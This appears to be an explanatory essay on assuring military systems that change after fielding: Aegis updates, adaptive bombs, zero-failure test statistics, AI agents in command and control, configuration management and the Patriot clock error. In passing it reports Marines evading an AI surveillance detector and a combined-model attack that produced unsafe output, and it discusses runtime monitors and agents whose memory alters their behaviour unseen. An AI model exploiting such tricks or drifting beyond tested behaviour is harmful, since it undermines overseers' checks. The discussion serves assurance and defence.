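# Verification, validation and utility assurance of adaptive military systems in use

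## How military systems change after fielding, and what has to be assured

Armed forces test a weapon or a piece of software before fielding it (placing it into operational use). For a long time they could assume that it would then stay more or less as tested, but many military systems now change after fielding. Engineers update the code and retrain the models, crews change the settings, and some systems store information or adjust themselves while they run. An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes in these ways. Since the tests that justified fielding it were done before these changes, somebody has to decide how far to trust the changed system.

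The US Navy faced that decision in the Red Sea in 2024. Its destroyers carry Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and weapons so that crews can detect, track and shoot down missiles and aircraft. In October 2023 the destroyer Carney shot down three cruise missiles launched from Yemen. Months of missile and drone attacks followed from the Houthis, a militant group based there. After each engagement, the ships supplied a "storyboard" of what had happened, along with radar and combat system data, which specialists in Dahlgren, Virginia, analysed with Navy laboratories and Lockheed Martin, the developer of the Aegis software. *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024) reports that crews got quick advice on tactics and on configuring their equipment, while engineers looked for fixes to Aegis itself. The Abraham Lincoln carrier strike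 group tested the altered software before the Navy sent it to ships already in the Middle East. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, whose centre led the work, credited the changes with "a significant increase in capability" but declined, for security reasons, to describe them.

Fixes took two weeks to three months to reach the fleet, and deployed ships got them first, according to the officer quoted in Aviation Week's *MDA, U.S. Navy Rapidly Updating Aegis Following Middle East Attacks*. Lockheed Martin (2025), in a sponsored post, added that crews installed updates themselves, "over the air". Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) reports that by January 2025 the Navy had used the feedback loop 55 times in 15 months, a figure that does not separate changes in tactics from changes in software.

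A configuration is everything that fixes how a system behaves at a given moment: hardware, code, model weights, settings, data, prompts, tools and retained memory. A baseline is an approved configuration against which engineers judge later changes. The Navy planned five Aegis baselines, 9.2.0 to 9.2.4, within a single generation of the software. Unusually, the Red Sea fixes went out between major baselines, through a process that the Navy calls Speed to Capability, while the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, DOT&E, was still working on the baselines. For the 2024 fiscal year, DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* recorded too little data to judge whether the Baseline 9 series was effective or suitable, and continuing concerns about hardware reliability and software stability. Marks may well be right about the fixes, but outsiders have little evidence beyond his word.

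Schmidt, Guertin and Robert write in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the Pentagon can field software faster than anyone can objectively assess it, and they use the Aegis update as an example. The pace has since increased. In April 2026 the admiral in charge of the Navy's combat systems said the Navy was sending improvements to deployed ships faster than ever (Taylor, 2026, *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*). A month later Lockheed Martin delivered a baseline that is supposed to start a six-month cycle of updates and certifications (Taylor, 2026, *Integrated Combat System baseline delivered to U.S. Navy by Lockheed Martin*).

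### Why forces want this

Military systems change after fielding because the enemy changes too. West, Keene and colleagues make this case for the Australian Army in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*. They want robots and AI systems that a force can modify "between engagements", either to respond to a changed environment or to exploit or counter a new technology. They distinguish this adaptability from flexibility, which means choosing from a fixed set of options, and from robustness, which means continuing to work under stress. Their typical example is a drone whose image-recognition model is updated overnight to recognise a new enemy uniform. They think that, to be tactically useful, an update should ideally follow the observation that prompted it within 24 to 48 hours.

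West and colleagues describe a training exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes and walking in single file. The training data contained nobody moving like that, so the software did not register them as people. They argue that the Marines would have done less well on the following days if engineers had retrained the model overnight. They may be right, though the Marines could also have found new tricks. Adaptation is still useful, because a detector that nobody can retrain remains vulnerable to the first trick that works.

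West and colleagues consider adaptation during contact with the enemy unrealistic with current technology, so systems would be adapted between engagements. This also leaves some time, if only a night, for somebody to check the change before lives depend on it. The idea is still a proposal, and West and colleagues find no framework in Australian doctrine for modifying autonomous systems in theatre.

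### Five kinds of change

Adaptation between engagements covers only part of what can happen to a fielded system.

**The surroundings change while the system stays fixed.** Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, who told Congress that the shell hit its targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6 per cent after six weeks of Russian adaptation. Confidential Ukrainian assessments, described in a Washington Post story that the Sun Journal reprinted, also found that the rate fell below 10 per cent, but over "a period of months". The shell had not changed, but Russian jamming had improved. Every weapon in service is open to this sort of change, including those not considered adaptive.

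**Operators alter settings or mission data.** Electronic-warfare aircraft carry libraries of radar signatures, which their software uses to recognise hostile emitters. When an enemy radar changes its signal, a new library changes what the aircraft recognises without any new code. Australia's Joint Electronic Warfare Operational Support Unit regularly produces such mission data files and sends them to deployed aircraft, a practice West and colleagues present as a model for robots. The advice to Red Sea crews on reconfiguring their ships' systems is another example of this kind of change.

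**Engineers retrain a model and release the new version.** West and colleagues report that in mid-2022 Russian troops adopted camouflage and decoys that confused the object recognition on small Ukrainian drones. Soldiers sent new images to volunteer technical teams, who retrained the model and issued a patch within days. This kind of change has therefore been used in combat, but in an improvised form. The improvisation worries the Australians because units that each fix their own drones can end up with inconsistent configurations and no quality control.

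The US Navy is building a more orderly way to update models after fielding. In February 2026 its secretary, John Phelan, described a data-collection kit, DECK, that "turns ships into learning systems, not static platforms", as FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) reported. But the DECK prototype gathered thousands of hours of camera and sensor data for training and ran no production AI aboard, according to its maker, Applied Intuition, in The Vanguard USA's *Navy fields Applied Intuition AI on 5 Burke destroyers*. A follow-on contract covers an AI lookout for five destroyers, with retrained models sent back to the ships at sea. The Navy has also awarded a contract of nearly $100 million for software that monitors and corrects mine-detection models, as ExecutiveBiz's *The Navy's AI Playbook* (2026) relayed from Reuters. These contracts are evidence of what the Navy intends, but they don't show that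 a warship has yet fought with a model retrained in this way.

**The system accumulates memory.** Some newer software can change without a new release. An AI agent is a program, built around a large AI model, that pursues a goal using tools such as databases and sensors, and many agents keep notes from one session to the next. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that maintains the shared picture of a naval task group while officers come and go on watch. What it stored on Monday can affect what it reports on Thursday, although its code and weights are the same on both days. No one has publicly documented a fielded military system of quite this kind, so for now this kind of change belongs with prototypes and early programmes. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched "Agent Network", a programme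 for agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and put options to commanders. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes an earlier, related Air Force prototype that builds up patterns of normal activity from intercepted electronic signals and flags departures from them.

**The system updates its own parameters during operation.** A narrow form of this has been in production for years in guided bombs. A guided bomb's autopilot contains gains, numbers that set how strongly the fins respond when the bomb strays from its intended motion. Engineers normally fix these numbers before flight. An adaptive controller changes them as the bomb falls, by comparing the bomb's actual motion with that of a reference model, an idealised bomb that responds as the designers want. In the simplest scheme, each gain changes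 at a rate proportional to the difference between the two motions multiplied by the signal that gain acts on, so the gains stop changing when the bomb tracks the reference perfectly.

An indirect adaptive controller estimates the physical properties of the airframe and calculates its gains from them, while a direct controller adjusts the gains without that estimate. *Adaptive Flight Control of Missiles* (2020) concentrates on direct control because a missile's airframe has to respond so fast. Wise and Lavretsky (2014), at Boeing, reported a first transition of adaptive control to the 500-pound version of the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a guided bomb. The American Automatic Control Council's biography *Kevin Wise* describes such controllers as "now being used in production". *L1 Adaptive Control and its Transition to Aerospace Applications* (2021) also lists munitions as in production,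 and includes the experimental X-36 aircraft and a modified F-15 among earlier flight programmes. Most of these accounts come from the developers or people close to them.

The bomb can be reconciled with the Australian view that adaptation in contact is unrealistic, because it adjusts only a few numbers, during a single fall, to bring its motion closer to one its designers specified beforehand. A target-recognition model that rewrote its own weights in battle would have no such reference, because nobody would be there to tell it which of its answers were right. Such models are still at the research stage, and much of the research concerns runtime assurance, in which a monitor and a trusted fallback keep an unverified component within set limits.

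The five kinds of change also leave different traces. A retrained model or a new mission data file normally arrives as a new version, which can be recorded through configuration management, the discipline of knowing and controlling what is running. Enemy jamming leaves no trace in the system's records, while accumulated memory leaves many traces of a change that nobody approved.

### Verified, valid, useful

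Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that the system, as specified and built, does what its users need in real use. Utility assurance is justified confidence that the system still helps those users achieve their mission with acceptable effort and risk.

An aerial target-recognition system can pass verification but fail validation and utility assurance, and the US Air Force has come close to demonstrating this. Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental program that had learned from images of a single surface-to-surface missile seen at an oblique angle. It performed well when conditions matched those images. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, and it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* also reports the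 more worrying figure of 90 per cent for the program's stated confidence in its answers.

Suppose the specification had covered only single missiles seen at oblique angles. The program would have passed verification with good figures. If the crews who received it flew overhead and looked for groups of launchers, it would have failed validation, because the specification had described the wrong job. It would also have failed on utility, partly for a separate reason. If the 25 per cent figure held for its alerts, an analyst facing a hundred of them would find about 25 real missiles. A confidence score stuck near 90 would not help her pick them out, so she would have to examine all hundred. Engineers could retrain the model on overhead images and pass validation, yet still leave her slower than she was without the program. The National Academies expect users to make that comparison, judging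 an AI-enabled system against how the job went before the AI arrived.

An autonomous dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran into a similar gap. In simulation, an AI agent had beaten an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. It was then flown in a real aircraft with a test pilot aboard who could disable it. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security recounts in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that pilots switched it off in response to many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited the researchers. The pilots may have been too cautious, but the agent could not help them while it was off.

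A change after fielding can also invalidate some of the three checks but not others, so which ones need repeating depends on the change. Jamming ruined the Excalibur shell's value to gunners, even though the shell still matched its drawings. Retraining a recogniser means repeating all three checks, because the new weights may have lost an ability that the old ones had.

### Who sets the conditions, and who changes them

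Richard and colleagues distinguish between command and control, which military usage combines in one phrase. Command sets intent and initial conditions, and control modifies those conditions as events unfold. For example, sending destroyers with a known version of Aegis to protect merchant shipping is command, while changing a radar setting after a drone attack is control. The distinction doesn't depend on who performs either function, so people can notice that a machine has taken over part of command or control before anyone has settled whether doctrine permits it.

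An adaptive system's configuration is one of its initial conditions. Engineers in Virginia who change it halfway through a deployment exercise some control over the system, whatever their job titles. An agent that chooses which sensors to query also exercises some control, because its choice determines what the staff will know. Richard and colleagues warn that such shifts in control often happen without the organisation explicitly deciding on them.

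Under the doctrine of mission command, Australian commanders state their intent and leave the method to subordinates, which gives junior leaders wide freedom over tactics. West and colleagues point out that this freedom does not extend to equipment. For example, a junior leader who can reroute a patrol on her own judgement is not allowed to retrain a drone that missed an ambush.

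## Why test results lose force when a system changes

People deciding how far to trust a changed system usually start from test results for an earlier version. Suppose a target recogniser made no mistakes in 300 trials. A poor recogniser could achieve this by luck, but one that failed in 1 per cent of trials would do so with probability 0.99^300, or about 0.049. Because that is less than one in twenty, the testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the recogniser's failure rate is below 1 per cent.

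The same reasoning works for other numbers of trials. If p is the failure rate and n the number of trials, all without failure, the upper bound is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty trials without failure support a failure rate below roughly 10 per cent, and 3,000 support one below 0.1 per cent. One failure among the 300 would raise the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

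The calculation holds only under three conditions. The system must stay the same during and after the trials, since otherwise there is no single failure probability p to bound. The trials must be representative of real use, because a recogniser's failure rate depends on what it has to recognise. They must also be independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds in the next, because the calculation multiplies their probabilities together.

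### What each kind of change does to the calculation

Jamming makes old trials unrepresentative. A thousand firings of the Excalibur shell without a failure, on a range without jamming, would have supported a failure rate below 0.3 per cent on such ranges. That result would still have held after the Russians adapted, but it would have been of little use to gunners in Ukraine.

A new mission data file changes the system itself, but engineers can sometimes show that the change is small. If the file changes only one radar's signature, and the software handles each radar separately, earlier trials against the other radars keep most of their value. Retraining an image recogniser can change every weight in the model, so its effects are not confined in this way, and a strict tester would reset the number of trials, n, to zero.

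Users may not notice when a change makes a system less reliable. If retraining raised the failure rate to 5 per cent, a crew that used the new version 20 times would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no failures. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that a claim about a deployed system "can lapse without an obvious failure". It lists retraining, sensor recalibration and new users among the causes.

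An agent that keeps notes changes after each trial, and the trials also stop being independent. Suppose testers run 300 trials as 30 sessions of ten, and whatever the agent concludes in the first trial of a session affects the other nine. In the extreme case each session yields only one independent result, so n is 30 and the bound is about 10 per cent instead of 1. The testers could restore independence by wiping the memory before every trial, but they would then be testing an agent with no notes, while an officer three weeks into a deployment will be using one that has accumulated them. Statisticians can also build doubt about independence into the bound, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) discusses, but this does not supply information missing from the trials.

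Systems that adjust themselves while running seem to be the worst case. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if the failure probability varies during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which takes even more testing. The adaptive guided bomb largely avoids this problem. If every bomb leaves the aircraft with the same starting gains and the same rule for changing them, testers can count a whole drop as one trial, because each drop repeats the same process even though the gains change during it. They could not do this for a system that carried its adjusted gains over to the next mission.

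### Rare failures

Even when all three conditions hold, testing becomes impractical for rare failures. To support a claim that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. For one in a million, they need three million. Butler and Finelli considered the strictest standard then expected of life-critical systems such as aircraft flight controls, which was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this standard fails on average once in about ten billion hours. At that rate, one test unit would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail, and 10,000 units running at once would take 114 years to produce a single failure. Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely cover more than ten units.

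Extrapolating from a series of improving versions does not generally solve this problem. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required standard after 23 fixes. But rarer bugs take longer to find, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the trend holds far beyond the data. The method is more practical for systems that act seldom and can be tested quickly. For a system that received one input a day and could be tested in a tenth of a second per input, testing would take about 16 months.

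Few uses of military AI require a failure rate as low as one in a billion. A recogniser that misses one vehicle in fifty may still be well worth having, and a few hundred trials can show that it performs that well. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest", but a modest level is sometimes all a commander needs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), research sponsored by Britain's Ministry of Defence, similarly concluded that methods for quantifying reliability do not suit every piece of software, but that managers who go without them where they are suitable may miss chances to reduce risk. Adequate reliability is harder to demonstrate for errors that must almost never happen, such as firing on a friendly aircraft.

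Frequent updates reduce what testing can show, because the testing has to fit between one version and the next. The overnight updates that West and colleagues want would leave testers about a day at most. If one trial takes five minutes on one test rig, a full day allows 288 trials. If the system passes every one, they support a claim that its failure rate is no higher than just above 1 per cent. More rigs or a fast simulator would allow more trials, but simulator results are evidence only to the extent that the simulator resembles the battlefield.

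### What an old version's record is worth

Discarding all earlier evidence after every patch seems wasteful when the old version has performed well for years. The 3/n rule leaves out what the assessor already knew. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that such knowledge is especially valuable when the trials show no failures, and that ignoring it to be conservative can backfire. They favour Bayesian methods, in which an assessor states her beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives.

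Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much an old record can contribute if the assessor is cautious. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails on at most one in a thousand demands (occasions on which it has to act), and 90 per cent sure that the new system is no worse than the old. The probability that both beliefs are true could be as low as 89 per cent, because her 1 per cent of doubt about the old system might not overlap with her 10 per cent of doubt about the new one. She then assumes the worst case that her beliefs allow, which is a 0.11 probability that the new system fails on every demand and a 0.89 probability that it fails on exactly one in a thousand. Before any testing, the chance that it fails on its next demand is therefore 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.001,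 or about 0.111.

Clean tests bring this down quickly. A system that always fails cannot pass even one test, so after ten clean tests the worst case is a system that fails about 10 per cent of the time and got through anyway. Littlewood and colleagues' formulas give these worst-case chances of failure on the next demand:

| Clean tests of the new version | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure | Certain |
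|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

Ten trials without a failure would, on their own, support only a 95 per cent upper bound of about 26 per cent on the chance of failure. That bound and an average chance of failure are different measures, but the gap between them is wide enough to show that the average depends mostly on the old system's record.

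The figure never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new version passes. The assessor has claimed nothing better than one failure in a thousand for the old system, and a cautious reading allows that the new one fails just as often. She can justify a lower figure if she has grounds for a stronger belief, such as some probability that the old system contains no faults. That belief may be reasonable for a short program that shuts down a reactor, but not for an image recogniser, which will always misread some pictures.

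Weak confidence in the new version can also increase the number of tests needed. In another example, the old system is described more fully, but confidence in the new one is still only 90 per cent. The cautious assessor then needs 100,000 tests without a failure to claim a failure probability of about 0.000114. A conventional calculation at 99 per cent confidence, which ignores the old system, requires 40,394 for the same claim.

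Littlewood and colleagues also warn that an assessor who is certain the new version is better will be too optimistic if she transfers her beliefs about the old version to it and revises them as test results arrive, even though this seems cautious. Part of her uncertainty was that the old version might have been very unreliable, and tests without failures soon rule out a system that bad. But the update may have turned a very unreliable system into a mediocre one, which can pass many tests and still fail in service.

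The weight of earlier test results therefore depends heavily on the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Programmers who fix a bug usually improve the software, and an added safety check can catch failures that the old system would have let through. Littlewood and colleagues offer both as grounds for confidence, but they chose the numbers in their examples arbitrarily and knew of no assessor who had quantified this confidence in practice. It is harder to justify for a retrained model, because nobody can identify a fault that the engineers removed and show that the rest is unchanged. A record of successful updates is weaker evidence than it seems, since the latest update may still have made the system worse.

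The same mathematics applies to an unchanged system in a new environment, as long as the assessor has reason to think that the new environment is no harder. Littlewood and colleagues mention that this belief proved wrong when engineers reused the Ariane IV rocket's guidance unit in Ariane V. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) develops the idea for self-driving cars that move to new operating conditions. The cars' earlier record gives a "meaningful but saturating" gain in confidence, so beyond some point a longer record adds little. The method does not yet cover software updates made at the same time. A military system will often be updated while its environment changes, and its enemy is trying to make that environment harder.

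### From the test to the field

Richard and colleagues ask more broadly whether the assumptions behind established test methods hold for AI agents in command and control. They reviewed 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from the US, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 practices. They counted a practice if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test, keeping only assumptions that the description stated or directly implied. They found eight assumptions, which they grouped into four clusters, and argue that agents weaken all eight.

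| Cluster | What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | It composes new actions from the tools it has |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs when they design the test | It chooses its own sources as it runs |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and platforms stay within a known set | Tools, units and other agents join later |
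| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow |
| Stability | Old evidence holds until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour with no declared change |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | One agent's output becomes another's input |
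| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | It leaves more to watch and less time to act |

Richard and colleagues illustrate the first assumption with a hypothetical agent that recommends how to move units around a theatre. One recommendation shifts a maintenance unit between two support areas, and another reassigns the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts recommendations by type would put both under "unit reassignment" and might test only the harmless one. For composability, they cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two AI models got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, although each model alone had complied less than 3 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that a deliberate attack of this sort differs considerably from a staff using several agents together.

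The fifth row of the table describes evidence currency, the assumption that a past test result still holds for the current system. Testers normally keep this assumption valid by retesting after a declared change. Suppose the agent that maintains a task group's shared picture passed its tests in March. By June it has stored months of observations and its own inferences from them, and the officer coming on watch cannot tell the two apart. Nobody has changed the software, so nothing prompts a retest.

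Richard and colleagues conclude that the weak point in such a situation is the argument in the assurance case rather than the evidence. An assurance case is a structured set of claims about a system, the evidence for them and the argument that connects the two. The agent did pass in March, and the claim that officers can rely on it may be clear, but the argument lacks a reason to think that the agent on watch in June will behave like the one that passed. More trials of the March agent would not supply that reason, though they think such evidence can still support narrower claims.

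The study states most of its limits. Richard and colleagues ran no trials. They inferred how agents strain test methods from descriptions of both, and supplemented the documents with about a dozen interviews with people they found through personal contacts. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems, and testers may do more in practice than official documents record. The argument about memory is the most convincing, because an agent that acts on what it has stored is no longer the agent that testers examined when its memory was empty. The study does not show how often this difference would change a decision that matters.

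They also leave supervisability largely unassessed. Assessing it would require experiments with human operators, which the documents they reviewed did not cover. It would also require a measured baseline of the agent's performance, because nobody can tell whether an officer trusts a system too much without knowing how good it is. This is a large omission, since commanders may well rely on the officer in charge to catch whatever the tests missed.

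### Freezing the model

Engineers can stop the system changing by locking the model, code and settings at the version that passed, and releasing no changes until they have been through their own tests. Every trial of the locked version then has the same p, so trials without failures accumulate as evidence about it.

This works well for an image recogniser without memory, and it can work for less predictable software too. Richard and colleagues note that large language models can give different answers to the same question even at settings that should make them repeatable. That randomness does not by itself invalidate the 3/n bound, as long as the probability of failure stays constant. If a frozen agent starts every mission with the same memory, testers can treat each complete mission as one trial, however much the agent's behaviour varies within it. They would get far fewer trials than by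 counting individual steps, but the trials would be independent.

Freezing a system does not stop its surroundings from changing, so it would not have helped the Excalibur shell or the surveillance system that the US Marines fooled. A known fault also remains until the next release, and on a six-month cycle that wait could last most of a deployment. The Navy evidently found such a delay unacceptable in the Red Sea.

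Freezing an agent's memory may defeat the agent's whole purpose. A navy would buy the agent with the shared picture so that each watch can use what the last one learned, and the agent can't provide that with its memory locked. If only the model is frozen, the memory can still change what the agent does without any change in the version number.

Richard and colleagues describe two compromises. Engineers can freeze the parts of an agent that act and let the rest adapt, though the frozen parts still act on whatever the adaptive parts pass to them. Or they can keep a frozen twin, a copy of the system exactly as certified, and periodically feed it a sample of the inputs that the fielded system has received. If the two respond differently, the fielded system no longer behaves like the one that passed the tests. Somebody still has to judge which response is right, because a system that has learned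 something useful at sea should respond differently from its twin.

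## Configuration management: knowing what is running

A frozen twin is useful only if engineers know exactly which version they certified, and an old test result helps a commander only if someone can show which units still run the version that passed. Configuration management provides this information through routine tasks, most of them clerical.

SAE International's *Configuration Management Standard* (2019), also called EIA-649C, defines five functions. Its companion for military work, *Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts* (2020), names them as planning and management, identification, change management, status accounting, and verification and audit. The Pentagon's handbook, *Configuration Management Guidance* (MIL-HDBK-61B, 2020), advises programme managers, but nobody can cite it as a requirement. To impose binding duties, a buyer can tailor the requirements in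 the SAE companion and write them into a contract. The Defense Standardization Program Journal (2021) praised the handbook project for moving ownership of the discipline from the government to an international industry committee.

### The functions, step by step

Planning settles who will do the other four jobs. A scout vehicle with a camera and a target recogniser can illustrate the rest.

**Identification** uses the system's requirements and design to produce a baseline and a list of configuration items, each with its own identifier. The previous edition of the Pentagon's handbook, *MIL-HDBK-61A*, defines a configuration item as any hardware, software or combination of the two that serves an end use and has been designated for separate management. For the scout vehicle, engineers have to decide whether the recogniser's weights are a separate item. If they treat the weights as part of the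 software, the record will list a retrained model as a new software version without showing that the code stayed the same. Serial numbers build on the identifier to distinguish vehicle 17 from vehicle 18. *Configuration Baselines*, by Metcalf, Hallenbeck and colleagues, names three kinds of baseline. A functional baseline sets out what the system must do, an allocated baseline divides those duties among its parts, and a product baseline describes the parts as built.

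**Change control** starts from the current baseline and a request to alter it. Under the older handbook, contractors could propose engineering changes or ask for deviations, permissions to depart from the baseline in certain units or for a limited time. Military units could ask to modify equipment they already had. Somebody then evaluates the effect on other items and documents, and the change authority (the person or body entitled to approve a change to a system in service) accepts or rejects the request. An accepted change leads to revised items and documents, which engineers verify. AFACPO's *Change Control* describes the same sequence of identifying, recording, evaluating, deciding and implementing for Air Force programmes. A scout crew may need only one line to ask that the recogniser ignore burnt-out tanks, but the evaluation will take more work because the vehicle's route planner may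 use the same alerts.

**Status accounting** collects information from the other functions on what the change authority has approved, which requests are waiting and what each crew has installed. Staff can use it to find out, for example, which vehicles still carry the old recogniser. Several versions are usually in service together, because approved configurations of one product can be in production, distribution, operation and disposal at the same time, according to SAE International. The Red Sea fixes to Aegis also put more than one version in service, because deployed ships received them before the rest of the fleet.

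An **audit** compares the record with the real system and lists the discrepancies. A functional audit checks whether an item performs as its documents require, and a physical audit checks whether the item as built matches them. The Pentagon's *Systems Engineering Guidebook* (2022) pairs the functional audit with the system verification review and places the physical audit after the production readiness review. That timing suits equipment that stays as built, but a vehicle that has been learning for six months needs another audit in the field.

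SAE International expects the designer and builder to manage a product's configuration at first, and whoever upgrades and services it to take over during operation. This handover can easily go wrong with a learning system, because the organisation that issues the updates may never have received the training data.

### Dhahran, February 1991

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to a timing error that grew for as long as the battery's computer kept running.

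After Patriot's radar first detects an object, the computer predicts where it will appear next and examines only a small area around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the object's velocity and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second, which the computer converted to seconds in 24-bit registers. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so each conversion introduced a small error. GAO's figures are consistent with cutting one tenth off after 23 binary places, which makes it too small by about 0.000000095. An hour contains 36,000 tenths of a second, so the clock fell behind by about 0.0034 seconds an hour.

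| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

GAO's report contains two inconsistencies. For 100 hours it lists a calculated time of 359,999.6667 seconds, but an error of 0.3433 seconds would give 359,999.6567. The shifts in metres also imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but the text gives 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,676 metres per second, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusion, because Patriot lost its target after about 20 hours of running and this battery had been running for more than 100.

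On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift in the range gate after eight hours. According to officials from that office, Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 per cent. Since the shift is proportional to running time, the limit is 8 × 50/20, or 20 hours. Army officials did not do this calculation at the time, because they assumed that other users were not running their systems continuously for eight hours or more. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the system would have reset the clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds.

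Part of the problem was that the Army had little data from its own batteries. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders decided against portable recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The Israelis used them, so they could send measurements.

Engineers modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each installation put a battery out of action for at least an hour or two. If the project office had recorded each battery's software version and the hours since its last restart, staff could have used the 20-hour limit to identify the batteries that needed a restart and sent each of them a short message. They would have needed both facts. The version alone would have shown that the Dhahran battery was waiting for a correction, but not that it was in danger, and the running time alone would not have distinguished it from a battery that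 already had the correction. A restarted battery might still have missed the Scud, but its radar would have searched in the right place.

### What to record when the system learns

Patriot's running time is a very simple example of retained state, which is whatever a system has stored or inferred during use and carries into later behaviour. It was a single number, but a learning system can carry far more. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) treats learning after deployment as a form of drift inside the system. Kapusta and Jin, who work at the Pentagon's AI office and MITRE, a research organisation, call for "careful configuration control" alongside monitoring and periodic retesting.

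Code and hardware belong in the record of any system. A learning system needs these entries too:

| Item | What a change can do | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Alter any of the model's answers | The exact file and the version it came from |
| Training data | Teach the model a mistake | Datasets, their versions and sources, and who labelled them |
| Thresholds | Produce more alerts, or fewer | Each value, who set it and when |
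| Prompts | Alter what an agent looks for or reports first | The full text |
| Tool permissions | Let an agent read or do something new | Each tool, its version and the access granted |
| Mission data | Alter which radars an aircraft recognises | The file version and its date |
| Retained memory | Carry an old conclusion into a new report | The contents, with a source for each entry |
| Running time | Let small errors build up | Hours since the last restart |

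Most of these changes need no new code. Suppose a recogniser gives every object a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alert at 0.8. A crew that lowers the threshold to 0.6 will get more alerts from the same code and weights, and the false-alarm rate that testers measured at 0.8 will no longer apply.

Official guidance covers this list unevenly. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took an invented AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They found that guidance on training data, tracing models and what should trigger retraining was weak or missing. Supplementary documents fill some of the gaps, but each programme office has to find them and work out how they apply. Because the programmes were invented, the study does not show how well real offices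 cope with the guidance.

### Hashes, snapshots and bills of materials

Engineers identify a file by its **hash**, a short string that a program calculates from the file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 method gives 64 characters however large the file is, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. If the hash of the weights file on vehicle 17 matches the hash of the approved file, the two files are for practical purposes certain to be identical. The check takes seconds, and the hash is small enough to send over a slow radio link.

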